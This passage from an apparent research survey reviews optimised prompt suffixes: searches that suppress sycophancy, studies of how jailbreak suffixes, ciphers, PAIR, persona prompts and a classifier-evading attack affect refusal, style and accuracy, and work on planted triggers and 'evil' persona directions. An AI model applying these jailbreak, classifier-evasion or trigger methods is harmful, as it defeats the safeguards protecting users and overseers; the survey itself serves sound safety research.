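where a is the activation at the last token after the model has read a question followed by the suffix. Dividing by the length of a means that only its angle to v matters. Take v = (2, 0). An activation of (4, 3) scores −1.6, while (0, 5) scores 0 because it is perpendicular to v. Pointing the other way, at (−4, 3), scores 1.6. The search therefore has no reason to stop once the trait component reaches zero.

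### Searching with a fluency penalty

Saini and colleagues search with evolutionary prompt optimisation (EPO), which Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar introduced in 2024. It adds a penalty for improbable text:

score(s) = f(s) − λ × (average of −log p over the suffix's tokens)

Here p is the probability the model gives each token, given the tokens before it, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose suffix A has f = 1.0 and an average penalty of 8, while suffix B has f = 0.6 and an average penalty of 4. A scores higher when λ = 0, but B scores higher when λ = 0.2, with −0.2 against −0.6 for A.

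The right value of λ isn't obvious in advance, so EPO tries many at once:

1. It starts with 100 random suffixes, each with its own value of λ.
2. It appends each suffix to a changing batch of training questions, computes the gradient and makes a shortlist of tokens for every position.
3. It makes new candidates by replacing one random token with a token from its shortlist.
4. It scores all the candidates and keeps the best one for each value of λ.
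5. From time to time, it keeps one good suffix and replaces the others with new starting points.

After 1,000 rounds, the search returns a range of suffixes, whereas GCG would return just one. Some are more fluent, and others have a stronger effect on the trait direction. The researchers then test the suffixes on held-out questions and choose among them.

"Fluent" here means probable according to the model, and the suffixes with the strongest effect were mostly fragments in several languages. Starting the optimisation from a sentence gave more readable results. EPO changed "It is important to correct misconceptions respectfully" to "question. It is essential to correct misconceptions", which lowered the error rate from 71.2% to 51.7%. The two texts differ so little in meaning that the improvement probably comes more from the model's sensitivity to wording than from a better instruction.

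### Results and ablations

Saini and colleagues score a suffix by computing the probability of each fixed answer option and recording which is higher. The table shows how often the undesirable option was more probable. For sycophancy, 50% counts as neutral, since the model then agrees with the user no more often than chance. The hallucination and myopic-reward columns are averages over the three models, and the last column averages all nine combinations of trait and model.

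| Method | Sycophancy, Llama 3.1 | Sycophancy, Qwen2.5 | Sycophancy, Gemma 3 | Hallucination | Myopic reward | All nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No suffix | 72.5% | 86.0% | 82.0% | 51.5% | 55.7% | 62.4% |
| Handwritten instruction | 70.5% | 72.0% | 80.0% | 46.9% | 45.3% | 55.5% |
| Trait direction edited in activations | 54.5% | 79.0% | 80.0% | 48.3% | 48.8% | 56.1% |
| GCG on answer probabilities | 55.8% | 73.5% | 58.7% | 48.8% | 49.3% | 53.6% |
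| ProTeGi | 54.8% | 56.1% | 71.5% | 44.5% | 37.0% | 47.4% |
| RESGA | 49.9% | 50.6% | 62.7% | 45.9% | 37.2% | 45.8% |
| SAEGA | 49.8% | 50.0% | 70.7% | 45.6% | 36.8% | 46.4% |

On Llama and Qwen, both new methods bring sycophancy to almost exactly 50%. They are less successful on Gemma, where plain GCG does better than either. The paper's headline result, a fall from 79.24% to 49.90%, matches SAEGA's average over Llama and Qwen, excluding Gemma.

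ProTeGi, in which GPT-4o criticises and rewrites a readable prompt, comes within two percentage points of the new methods overall. It is slightly ahead of them on hallucination and about level on myopic reward, so their advantage comes from sycophancy. A handwritten instruction also beats both on hallucination with Qwen, at 34.8% against about 41%. The overall average is an awkward measure because it treats 50% as middling for every trait, although 50% is the stated goal for sycophancy.

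The researchers removed one part of the method at a time:

| Version | Average over all nine |
|---|---|
| Random direction instead of the trait direction | 67.5% |
| Random token swaps instead of gradient-guided ones | 57.7% |
| Answer probabilities as the objective | 53.6% |
| RESGA | 45.8% |
| SAEGA | 46.4% |

Suffixes optimised with a random direction did worse than no suffix, so the trait direction contributes. Random swaps helped somewhat, but the gradient made the search much more effective.

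The third version is harder to interpret because its nine results are identical to those of the GCG baseline, so the two rows are presumably the same experiment. If that experiment used EPO with a different loss, the gain of seven or eight points comes from optimising activations. If it used ordinary GCG, the search method also changed, and the gain could come from either change.

### Does the score measure the trait?

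The researchers noticed that the sycophantic answer was often option A, and that some suffixes, particularly those from RESGA, contained a "b". The "b" makes the model more likely to choose B, whatever the question is about. The researchers attribute this effect to induction heads, attention heads that help a model repeat tokens from earlier in the prompt.

The problem may not be limited to sycophancy or RESGA. One of the SAEGA suffixes shown for myopic reward on Llama contains "Answerologists: B", and SAEGA's lowest error rate, 31.5%, is for that trait and model. The example is worrying, though it isn't clear that this suffix produced the reported score.

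A score of 50% makes the problem worse, because a suffix that always made the model choose B would also score 50% if the sycophantic answer were A in half the questions. A suffix that confused the model into guessing would score about the same. The researchers describe SAEGA's effect as statistically indistinguishable from random choice, which fits both a model that has stopped flattering the user and one that no longer responds to the question's content. Activation-Guided GCG, which also had no target text, similarly removed refusal phrases without producing many harmful answers.

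Even a suffix that was not optimised for any trait can change these scores a lot. In the ablation with a random direction, Gemma's error rate on the hallucination questions rose from 58.0% to 84.7%. A large change in the score is therefore weak evidence that a trait has changed.

Some evidence does suggest that the effect is real. SAEGA's suffixes made the model less likely to begin with words such as "Yes" and "Agree", and more likely to use "However" and "But". For myopic reward, words such as "Future" and "Wait" became more likely. These changes go beyond a preference for one letter, but they are still only shifts in word probabilities, which a reader can't judge as answers.

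The researchers also checked for general damage by measuring how well the models predicted Wikipedia text placed after the suffixes. Perplexity fell slightly for Llama and Gemma and rose from 10.9 to 12.5 for Qwen. The models could still process ordinary text, but this check does not test whether they understood the questions. Repeating the sycophancy test with the answer letters swapped would be more informative.

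The researchers chose suffixes using held-out validation questions and also reported results on held-out validation questions. If these were the same questions, picking the best of up to 100 suffixes would also make the scores higher than they would be on new ones.

### From suppressing a trait to inducing one

RESGA and SAEGA only suppress traits. Reversing the sign of f would make the search favour suffixes that strengthen them, and Saini and colleagues warn that others could adapt their method to produce harmful behaviour. Their experiments don't show whether the reversed search would work. Training has already made the models quite sycophantic, and moving them to the middle of a two-option scale may be much easier than giving them a trait they rarely show.

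Testing this would require free-form answers. *Steering at the Source* (2026), which adds trait directions to activations instead of searching for tokens, uses a suitable measure. GPT-4.1 mini gives each answer one score for how strongly it expresses the trait and another for coherence. The researchers used 200 test samples per trait and checked its scores against human ratings. A suffix that only inserted a letter would barely raise the trait score, and one that confused the model would lower the coherence score.

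The REINFORCE objective accepts any score between 0 and 1, so the search could use a judge of sycophancy instead of a judge of harm. Adding a term for the trait direction to the objective might speed up the search, as the refusal direction did for Huang and colleagues, while the judge kept the answers on topic. The final test would need a different judge and new questions, since the search could exploit the first judge's mistakes.

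*Persona Jailbreaking in Large Language Models* (2026) comes closer to measuring an induced trait. It compares nine ways of manipulating a model through user input, including a universal adversarial suffix, by measuring five personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism) before and after each manipulation. However, that suffix was designed to override earlier instructions, so any trait change it causes is a side effect of a jailbreak. The paper's own method, PHISH, targets chosen traits but works without access to the model's weights or logits, so it cannot show what a gradient-guided search for a trait would achieve.

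## Do jailbreak suffixes change a model's style and ability as well as its refusals?

Some suffixes that break refusals also change the form of a model's ordinary answers, for instance by turning them into bullet points. The clearest cases come from a search method other than GCG, and several are embedding suffixes, which can't be typed as text. Attacks that rewrite or encode a request can make a model far less accurate, but the limited evidence on GCG suffixes suggests that they reduce accuracy only slightly or not at all.

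### Suffixes trained on harmless answers

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Unleashing the Unseen*, tested whether a suffix could break refusals if the search had only ever seen harmless text. They took 1,000 harmless prompts from Alpaca, a public set of instructions, and had Llama 2 7B put the answers into verse or numbered points. GPT-4 then filtered out anything harmful or of low quality. For each format, they searched for one suffix that would make a model give these answers, using the loss

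L(s) = (1/N) Σ_j L_j(s) + λ D(s)

Here L_j is the target-string loss for prompt j, with the whole reformatted answer as the target. D is the average distance between the suffix's vectors and the nearest token embeddings. Setting λ to 0 gives an embedding suffix, while setting it to 10 keeps the vectors close to real tokens.

Unlike GCG, the search runs ordinary gradient descent on the vectors, for 500 steps. To produce a token suffix, the software replaces each vector with the nearest real token every ten steps and tests the result.

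Zhao and colleagues appended each finished suffix to 500 harmless Alpaca prompts to see whether the format appeared, and to 520 AdvBench requests to see whether the model still refused. GPT-4 Turbo judged both sets of responses and rated harmfulness from 1 to 5. These are the results for the token suffixes.

| Model | Format in training | Harmless answers in that format | ASR on harmful requests | Average harmfulness |
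|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | Verse | 88.4% | 0.0% | 1.00 |
| Llama 2 7B | Numbered points | 87.0% | 67.8% | 3.64 |
| Mistral 7B | Verse | 77.0% | 66.8% | 2.74 |
| Mistral 7B | Numbered points | 88.4% | 88.3% | 4.32 |

On Llama 2, the two suffixes change the style of harmless answers about equally well, but only the suffix for points breaks refusals. A suffix can therefore change style without affecting refusal, and it can break refusals without being trained on harmful text. The format scores look reliable, since manual ratings were within three percentage points of GPT-4 Turbo's in every row.

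The embedding suffixes show the same pattern. On Llama 2, the verse suffix produced verse in 96.4% of harmless answers but had an attack success rate (ASR) of only 3.8%, compared with 99.4% for the points suffix. On Llama 3 8B, the ASRs were 5.4% for verse and 93.6% for points.

The Mistral results are less informative because Zhao and colleagues don't report how often it answered the harmful requests without a suffix. It complied with about half of Turbal and colleagues' requests without any attack, so the verse suffix may have done little to increase compliance. There is also no baseline for format. Chat models often use lists unprompted, so not all of the answers in list form can be attributed to the suffix. The missing baseline matters much less for verse, which is rare in ordinary answers.

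### Why would points break refusals when verse does not?

One likely reason is that answers in numbered points tend to open with "1.", so training on them pushes the model towards a fixed first token that does not begin a refusal, much as the target "Sure, here is" does. A poem can begin with almost any word and can itself be a refusal, like the mock-Shakespearean ones that Geiping and colleagues got from Llama 2.

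Zhao and colleagues suggest another reason: many harmful requests call for step-by-step instructions. A model may therefore associate lists with complying. To separate the two explanations, one could train a suffix on answers that give numbered points only after an opening sentence whose wording varies. If that suffix still stopped the model from refusing, the fixed opening could not be the whole reason.

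The link between answering in points and complying also appears without a suffix. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned several models on 1,000 harmless answers in each format, then sent them plain harmful requests.

| Fine-tuning data | ASR, Llama 2 7B | ASR, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% |
| Random harmless answers | 20.2% | 0.5% |
| Verse | 14.2% | 4.9% |
| Numbered points | 80.4% | 72.7% |

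A 2024 paper led by Luxi He found that the harmless fine-tuning examples that most damaged safety were often lists, bullet points or maths questions. The effect of points is therefore unlikely to be a quirk of one suffix search. But fine-tuning changes the model's weights, so these results don't show how a suffix produces the effect.

### Suffixes trained on harmful answers

In another experiment, Zhao and colleagues trained suffixes on 1,000 pairs of harmful requests and answers, which made their method a universal jailbreak attack. Their best token suffix had an attack success rate of 77.8% on Llama 2, about the same as the best of 1,000 GCG suffixes (76.7%). They then appended their suffixes to harmless prompts and looked for a common style in the answers.

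| Style of the harmless answers | Kind of suffix | Harmless answers with that style | ASR on harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programs in BASIC, an old programming language | Embedding | 54–63% | About 90% |
| Repeated phrases and sentences | Embedding | 54–63% | About 90% |
| Bullet points | Token | 78–79% | 77.8% |
| Storytelling | Embedding | 24–29% | 93.5% |

When asked for three tips for staying healthy, the model with the BASIC suffix wrote numbered lines of code that printed advice about fruit and vegetables. With the repetition suffix, it announced its tips twice and then recommended eating "plenty of food".

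The bullet-point suffix is the most relevant to ordinary attacks, because someone could type it. Its ASR and harmfulness score match those of the best token suffix in the comparison with GCG, so they are presumably the same suffix. If so, a jailbreak about as strong as GCG's best also changed the form of most harmless answers. Some of those answers would have contained bullet points anyway, and without a baseline we can't tell how many.

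It is hard to tell how common such effects are. Zhao and colleagues selected the examples by eye and don't say how many suffixes they examined. They acknowledge that not every suffix produced a style they could recognise. The storytelling test was generous, since an answer could pass by giving a location for the setting, yet only about a quarter passed.

The results may not carry over to GCG suffixes, which Zhao and colleagues did not check for style. Their own search fits whole answers, so it can pick up any format the training answers share. GCG's usual target is only an opening phrase, which gives the search little information about format, though the BASIC example suggests a suffix can also produce a style that its training answers probably didn't have. The models were also old by the time of publication. The first version of the paper appeared in 2024, and the suffix experiments used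 Llama 2, Llama 3, Vicuna and Mistral 7B.

### Does the suffix dominate the prompt?

To measure a suffix's influence inside the model, Zhao and colleagues compared three activations at the last layer, just before the answer begins. One comes from the prompt alone, another from the suffix alone, and the last from the two together. They used the Pearson correlation,

r(X, Y) = cov(X, Y) / (σ_X σ_Y)

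where X and Y are two activations, cov is their covariance and σ is the standard deviation of each one's entries. The correlation is 1 when the entries rise and fall in perfect proportion and 0 when they have no linear relationship.

As an example, if an activation had only three entries, the prompt alone might give (2, 0, −2), the suffix alone (0, 2, −2), and the two together (0.5, 1.5, −2). The combined activation would have a correlation of 0.69 with the prompt's and 0.97 with the suffix's. Both correlations can be high at once because they are not shares of a total.

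| Suffix | Correlation with the prompt alone | Correlation with the suffix alone |
|---|---|---|
| Twenty exclamation marks | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| GCG, one suffix per request | 0.57 | 0.73 |
| Verse (embedding) | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| Numbered points (embedding) | 0.47 | 0.78 |
| BASIC (embedding) | 0.17 | 0.83 |
| Repetition (embedding) | 0.30 | 0.89 |

The suffixes that break refusals all move the model's activation away from the one the prompt produces and towards the one the suffix produces. This fits the evidence that GCG suffixes hijack attention. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the attacks succeed because features learned from harmful answers override the prompt.

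The correlations can't establish that cause because the activation may already reflect whether the model is about to refuse. The push measured by Ball and colleagues has the same limitation. Llama 2 refuses nearly all harmful requests with or without the verse suffix, and activations before refusals should resemble one another. The 0.95 correlation for verse could therefore be a result of the refusal.

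The correlations are also weak evidence about style. The verse suffix hardly changed the activation on harmful requests, yet it turned nearly all of Llama 2's answers to harmless prompts into verse. Measuring the suffix's correlation on those harmless prompts would have better tested whether a style has to dominate the prompt to appear.

### What is a jailbroken answer worth?

A change of style can make an answer less useful to an attacker. On Vicuna, the embedding suffix for verse had an ASR of 91.8% and an average harmfulness of 3.38, compared with 98.4% and 4.93 for points. If every failed attack scored 1, the successful ones averaged about 3.6 in verse and 5.0 in points. The poems may have left out details, or the judge may have given them lower scores because they were in verse.

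*A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and colleagues, 2024), which introduced the StrongREJECT judge, reported more generally that jailbreaks that got past safety training tended to make the model less capable. Earlier ways of scoring attacks had missed this. But the quality of a harmful answer is hard to grade, because checking something like a weapon design takes expertise, and there is usually no version of the same model without safety training to use for comparison.

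In *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) avoided both difficulties by making models refuse questions that have known answers. The questions covered biology and maths, and were mainly 1,000 multiple-choice questions from WMDP, a test of hazardous knowledge, and 1,000 school maths problems from GSM8K. They made some models refuse with a system prompt that forbade the topic, and others with fine-tuning. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, they reworded maths problems to involve bombs or drug trafficking, so that the model's own safety training would make it refuse. They kept a problem only if the model could solve a version about unicorns or magic potions, to check that strange wording alone did not stop it from finding the answer.

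The jailbreak tax is the share of the original accuracy that the attack destroys:

tax = (A_base − A_jail) / A_base

A_base is the model's accuracy before it learned to refuse, and A_jail is its accuracy on the questions it answers under attack. Refusals don't count towards A_jail, so an attack that rarely gets past them can still have a tax of zero. Llama 3.1 70B originally solved 93.9% of the GSM8K problems. If a jailbroken version solved 47% of those it attempted, the tax would be about 50%.

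Nikolić and colleagues tested eight attacks. The largest losses in accuracy came from PAIR, in which another language model keeps rewriting the request until the target complies. With the system prompt in place, PAIR reduced Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy on GSM8K by up to 91%, so it solved fewer than one problem in ten. An instruction that overrode the ban did not reduce accuracy, so the refusal training had not removed the ability. Fine-tuning the refusals away, or filling the prompt with examples of forbidden questions and answers, reduced accuracy only slightly.

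The drop in accuracy also appeared with real safety training. PAIR and TAP, a related method that explores several rewrites at once, got Claude 3.5 Haiku to answer more than 99% of the reworded problems, but attacks on this model lowered accuracy by up to 26%. In an example with a different attack, the model correctly calculated a 20-kilogram difference between two workers' pay in a problem about cargo. When the cargo was changed to drugs, the jailbroken model gave a long explanation and the wrong answer, 7 kilograms.

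The tax did not fall as models grew from 8 to 405 billion parameters, or rise as the maths problems got harder. It also had no clear relationship with the jailbreak's success rate.

GCG was the only gradient-optimised suffix among the eight attacks, and Nikolić and colleagues ran it only on the 8- and 70-billion-parameter Llama models. GCG and TAP succeeded about equally often on GSM8K but reduced accuracy by very different amounts. Since TAP was among the most damaging attacks, GCG presumably reduced accuracy much less. The 91% figure therefore shouldn't be read as the accuracy lost to adversarial suffixes. Attacks that rewrite the prompt can also lower accuracy by changing the question, although the researchers tried to prevent this in one version of PAIR by telling the attacking model not to change it.

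### Newer models lose less

*Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests 28 jailbreaks on Anthropic's Claude models, from Haiku 4.5 to Opus 4.6. Nineteen hide the request in a cipher, such as Morse code or chess moves. The rest rely mostly on role-play or instructions planted in the prompt. The researchers, who work at Anthropic, applied each jailbreak to five sets of multiple-choice science questions, mostly in biology, with ten ways of asking the model to reason. They kept the best result for each jailbreak and for the baseline without one.

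The table shows accuracy without a jailbreak, followed by the average over all 28.

| Test | Haiku 4.5 | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6, maximum thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 64.6% → 39.1% | 83.3% → 68.5% | 92.4% → 87.3% |
| WMDP (biology) | 82.2% → 55.1% | 88.5% → 82.4% | 89.9% → 87.8% |
| VCT (virology) | 47.9% → 32.7% | 71.9% → 63.8% | 71.9% → 67.4% |
| ProtocolQA (laboratory protocols) | 53.7% → 37.5% | 68.5% → 64.5% | 66.7% → 66.7% |
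| CloningScenarios (DNA cloning) | 57.6% → 39.7% | 75.8% → 62.7% | 97.0% → 73.2% |

Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its accuracy on average, and Opus 4.6 with maximum thinking lost 7.7%. Most of Opus's loss came from CloningScenarios, where encoding makes already long questions much longer. On the other four tests, its accuracy fell by about three percentage points on average.

Two of the 28 attacks use optimised strings. One wraps the question in GCG strings from an existing dataset, and it reduced accuracy by close to zero on every model. The other, Boundary Point Jailbreaking, puts a string before the question that is optimised without gradients to fool the separate classifiers that screen Claude's conversations. It evaded them in 92% to 100% of tests and reduced the accuracy of the models they protect by less than 5%.

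Longer jailbreaks generally reduced accuracy more, with a rank correlation of 0.69 between the number of tokens added and the accuracy lost (1 would mean that the two orderings matched exactly). A typical GCG suffix adds only about twenty tokens. The prompt's perplexity was not significantly related to the drop in accuracy, so a string that looks like gibberish doesn't necessarily disrupt the model's reasoning.

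Losses were larger when the model had to act as a research agent, using tools over many steps. Nine jailbreaks reduced the score of a version of Opus 4.6 without safety training by an average of 40% on 30 biology tasks. Boundary Point Jailbreaking also did much more damage in this setting. Zhu, Wang and colleagues attribute this to text in the attack that distracted the agent from its instructions. They call these results preliminary, partly because the agents did not keep to the cipher as instructed.

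### Why the two studies disagree

The studies used different kinds of attack. PAIR and TAP, which caused the worst losses in Nikolić and colleagues' study, rewrite the request for each question. The 28 jailbreaks in the Claude study are fixed templates, and the ones without a cipher insert the question word for word. A better model can learn to decode Morse code, but it can't recover a detail that a rewrite has removed.

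Better decoding explains much of the improvement across Claude models. In a check of GPQA transcripts, successful decoding of a cipher correlated with answer quality at 0.79, and Opus 4.5 could read several ciphers that Haiku 4.5 could not. *Jailbreak-Tuning* (2025) had already found that attacks using ciphers or rarely used languages produced worse answers than their low refusal rates implied, and warned that these attacks could become more dangerous as models got better at reading such text.

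The studies also measured different things. Nikolić and colleagues measured accuracy only on questions that a model had learned to refuse but answered under attack. Zhu, Wang and colleagues used harmless questions and measured accuracy whether or not the jailbreak could get past any safeguard. Most of their jailbreaks could not get past Anthropic's current classifiers. They also chose the best of ten ways to ask, which allowed for an attacker who adapts, while the earlier study had no comparable step.

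The papers' findings on individual attacks conflict less than their titles suggest. Each found attacks that barely reduced the model's ability, and the attacks that reduced it much more were ones that altered or encoded the request. Running PAIR and TAP on the newest models would show whether greater capability also protects against the loss caused by rewriting. The large Llama models did no better than the small ones, which suggests that size alone doesn't.

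### GCG suffixes on harmless prompts

The GCG result on Claude is the closest measurement we have of how these suffixes affect a model's answers to ordinary questions. It is weak evidence about a working attack because the suffixes were not optimised against Claude, and a suffix that has no effect on a model's refusals may have no effect on its accuracy either. *The Jailbreak Tax* did optimise GCG suffixes against the Llama model it tested, but it used questions the model had learned to refuse.

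A suffix that works probably has some side effects. *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* reports that many GCG suffixes make compliance more likely than a row of exclamation marks does, even when the experimenter has already supplied the agreeable opening of the answer. These suffixes must therefore keep affecting the answer after its first words. The foreign-language answers that Huang and colleagues saw and the more natural openings under the entropy objective also suggest side effects, but both came from harmful requests.

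A direct test would take GCG suffixes that break an open model's refusals and append them to harmless questions with known answers. Random tokens of the same length would be the control, since any added text might lower accuracy slightly. The test should also record the length, language and format of the answers, because a suffix like the one that produced bullet points could change the form of most answers without making any of them wrong.

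## Does a jailbreak suffix change the model's persona?

No published study seems to have directly tested whether a jailbreak suffix changes the model's persona. Indirect evidence from readable role-play prompts, fine-tuned models and edited activations shows that a change of persona can stop a model from refusing, but also that a model can lack refusals and otherwise keep its usual character. A successful suffix could therefore work with or without changing the persona.

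### Two explanations of the same attack

Suppose a suffix makes a model write a phishing email. The suffix may have only switched off refusal, in which case the model should still answer questions about marriage or politics as it normally does. Or the model may now be answering as a different character, one with no objection to fraud, and that character should also show in its other answers.

Both explanations fit the same attack success rate (ASR), so the test has to use questions the model would never refuse. Let T(q, s) be a judge's average score for how strongly the answers to question q express a trait, such as malice, when suffix s follows the question. Over N unrelated questions, the persona effect of the suffix is

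Δ(s) = (1/N) Σ_j [T(q_j, s) − T(q_j, r)]

where r is a random string of the same length. If the suffix only switches off refusal, Δ should be close to zero for every trait. If it changes the persona, Δ should be clearly different from zero for at least one trait, and the change should appear on most of the questions. A suffix that raises malice by 50 points on one question in ten has the same Δ as one that raises it by 5 points on all ten, but the first result looks more like a quirk of one question than a persona.

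*Persona Jailbreaking in Large Language Models* comes closest to testing whether a jailbreak suffix changes a model's persona. It uses a universal suffix, but a change in personality scores means little without a comparison with random text. RESGA and SAEGA optimise suffixes to target personality traits, but those suffixes were not designed to break refusals.

### Compliance without a change of character

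The best evidence that a model can answer harmful requests without having a malicious persona is a "helpful-only" version of GPT-4o, which OpenAI trained without refusals and rewarded for answering every query. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) gave this model 44 questions that might bring out bad character, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. It scored 7% for misalignment, which they define as malicious intent or the promotion of illegal or unethical acts. The bad answers were of a few narrow kinds, such as suggesting suicide to a vulnerable user, and the model showed no general malice.

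The researchers then fine-tuned both this model and the ordinary GPT-4o on bad advice. Both became broadly misaligned to a similar degree, so refusal training had not protected the ordinary model's character. But refusal and character aren't completely separate. When they used reinforcement learning on a different model, o3-mini, the helpful-only version became substantially more misaligned than the ordinary one.

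Arditi and colleagues' preliminary finding that removing the refusal direction left personality unchanged supports the same conclusion. But a suffix also moves activations in other directions, as the orthogonal shift shows, so it could have side effects that neither of these interventions has.

In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) intervened on the weights instead. They looked for parameters that supported harmful answers but mattered little for ordinary tasks, and set them to zero. Removing about 0.0005% to 0.001% of all parameters sharply reduced harmful answers under several jailbreaks and left most general abilities intact. When they also removed the model's ability to refuse, it often answered harmful requests with incoherent text.

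To write a harmful answer, a model therefore has to do more than not refuse. The extra requirement may still be much narrower than a persona, since such a small change to the weights could disrupt harmful answers without disrupting most other tasks.

### Does the model still represent the request as harmful?

If a model complies with a request but still represents it as harmful, one might conclude that the attack has not changed the model's character. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) tested how the harmfulness and refusal directions differ. The researchers added a question to each request, asking whether it could cause harm, and told the model to answer "Certainly" or "No". Moving the activations for harmless requests along the harmfulness direction began to change the answer to "Certainly", while moving them along the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

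They then measured both signals under three kinds of jailbreak, including adversarial suffixes, and some jailbreaks suppressed only the refusal signal.

This pattern doesn't rule out a change of persona, because role-play produces it too. *HARC* (2026) reports that on Llama 3.1 8B, successful DAN ("Do Anything Now") prompts, which tell the model to play a character without rules, suppressed the refusal direction but left the harmfulness direction active. Such a character can recognise that a request is harmful and still comply. PAIR, which rewrites the request, suppressed the harmfulness direction and left the refusal direction active. *HARC* excludes gradient-based suffixes because Arditi and colleagues had already analysed them.

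### Features for a toxic persona

Much of the research on bad personas began with emergent misalignment, in which narrow fine-tuning makes a model misbehave on unrelated questions. A 2025 paper led by Jan Betley reported that GPT-4o gave malicious answers to ordinary questions after fine-tuning on insecure code. This mostly didn't happen when the training data presented the same code as material for a security course, so the model was probably generalising from the kind of author who would write insecure code without saying so.

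Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues looked for the cause with a sparse autoencoder. They ranked its 2.1 million features by how much their activation rose after fine-tuning, then added each of the top 1,000 to the ordinary model's activations to see which ones caused misalignment. The strongest, which they call the "toxic persona" feature, activates on quotations from morally dubious characters. Adding it made GPT-4o answer like a comic-book villain, and subtracting it from the misaligned models made them behave better.

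They also measured the feature on 15,000 jailbreak prompts collected from the internet and 15,000 harmless instructions. Another model sorted the jailbreaks by whether they described a rule-breaking character in detail, which makes them persona jailbreaks. The feature is stronger on a randomly chosen persona jailbreak than on a randomly chosen jailbreak of another kind 93% of the time, and stronger than on a randomly chosen harmless instruction 96% of the time.

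Jailbreaks therefore differ in how much they depend on this feature. The measurement is also ambiguous, because a prompt's description of a villain could activate the feature even if the model doesn't go on to act like one. A GCG suffix usually doesn't describe anyone. For suffixes, measuring the feature while the model writes its answer would be more informative.

### Role-play prompts and refusal

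Some readable prompts stop a model from refusing by giving it a role. *Enhancing Jailbreak Attacks on LLMs via Persona Prompts* (2025) reports how often two OpenAI models refused harmful requests with and without an optimised persona prompt.

| Model and test set | Refusals, plain request | Refusals, with persona prompt | Refusals, with paraphrased persona prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, AdvBench | 98.7% | 1.3% | 30.2% |
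| GPT-4o mini, TrustLLM | 84.8% | 3.4% | 22.4% |
| GPT-4o, AdvBench | 99.2% | 0.8% | 26.7% |
| GPT-4o, TrustLLM | 90.9% | 2.2% | 23.3% |

Paraphrasing the prompts weakened them but left most of their effect, so much of that effect must come from their meaning, though the exact wording evidently matters too. These results are refusal rates, so they don't measure how useful the answers were.

An earlier study, *Who's asking?* (2024), used a model to rewrite AdvBench requests so that they were less obviously harmful. About 10% became harmless, and these served as controls. The study found that its interventions selectively affected the tested model's willingness to answer the harmful requests.

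In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) had three open models play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and averaged the activations for each role. They defined the Assistant Axis as the difference between the average activation in the models' default character and the average over the roles. Persona jailbreaks produced harmful answers 65.3% to 88.5% of the time, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% without a jailbreak. Moving activations towards the Assistant end of the axis reduced these rates significantly. After this change, the model usually still discussed the topic but gave a harmless answer.

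Distance from the default character doesn't determine whether a persona is harmful. The "angel" and "demon" personas are about equally far from the Assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers. Two of the models wrote mystical, poetic prose when moved very far from the default. A suffix that pushed activations far in that direction might therefore make a model sound strange without making it malicious.

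All this evidence shows that adopting a persona can stop a model from refusing, but not whether an attack that stops refusals must also change the model's persona.

### An "evil" direction in successful jailbreaks

*Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (Su, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to linking a successful attack to a trait direction. It uses the method of a 2025 paper led by Runjin Chen, which calls such directions persona vectors. According to *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026), Chen's paper compared activations under evil and kind system prompts and found that narrow fine-tuning shifted models' personas broadly enough to account for emergent misalignment.

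Su and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 14B on answers written in an evil character, then framed harmful requests to suit that character. The framed requests succeeded 76% of the time on the fine-tuned Llama and 81% on the fine-tuned Qwen, but at most 1% of the time on the original models. On the fine-tuned Qwen, activations lay far along the evil direction during successful attacks but stayed near the baseline during failed direct requests.

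The successful prompts had the persona framing and the failed ones did not, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the framing from that of a successful jailbreak. It also averages activations over the answer, so the words in an evil answer could alone raise the measurement. Separating these effects would require direct requests that succeeded and framed requests that failed. The researchers describe the evidence as correlational.

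In a second experiment, more relevant to suffixes, Su and colleagues fine-tuned models on 500 evil answers to prompts that began with a trigger, such as the word "SUDO", and 500 ordinary answers to prompts without it. The trigger then brought out the evil character, which otherwise stayed near its baseline level. So a short string can switch on a persona without describing it, at least when training has linked the two. It is unknown whether GCG can find such a string in a model without planted triggers.

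### Why these results may not apply to suffixes

Fine-tuning changes the weights the model uses for every prompt, while a suffix affects only the conversation that contains it. A role-play prompt also affects only one conversation, but it specifies a persona, whereas GCG selects tokens for their effect on the loss. When that loss is computed on harmful requests, nothing in the search favours tokens that change the model's answer to a question about marriage.

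Even fine-tuning and role-play don't produce the same kind of bad behaviour. Li, Dai and colleagues measured how far each test question lay from the fine-tuning data in the original model's activation space. After fine-tuning, the model gave more evil answers to questions closer to that data. The rank correlation between distance and evilness averaged −0.73 over twelve combinations of model and dataset. When they used an evil system prompt instead, it averaged only −0.08 over four models. They conclude that emergent misalignment is not a general evil persona.

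Results varied widely between models around that average. The correlation for the evil prompt was +0.69 on Gemma 3 27B and −0.66 on Olmo 3.1 32B, where it was almost the same as after fine-tuning. The result shows that evidence from one kind of intervention may fail to predict the effects of another. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) also reports that the breadth of emergent misalignment depends on the fine-tuning method.

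Trait directions may not carry over between fine-tuned versions of a model either. Li, Dai and colleagues fine-tuned Olmo on bad medical advice and measured a misalignment rate of 4.48%. Removing that model's own misalignment direction lowered the rate to 1.30%, but removing a direction computed from a version fine-tuned on insecure code raised it to 15.28%. A low projection onto one "evil" direction would therefore be poor evidence that a suffix had left the persona unchanged.

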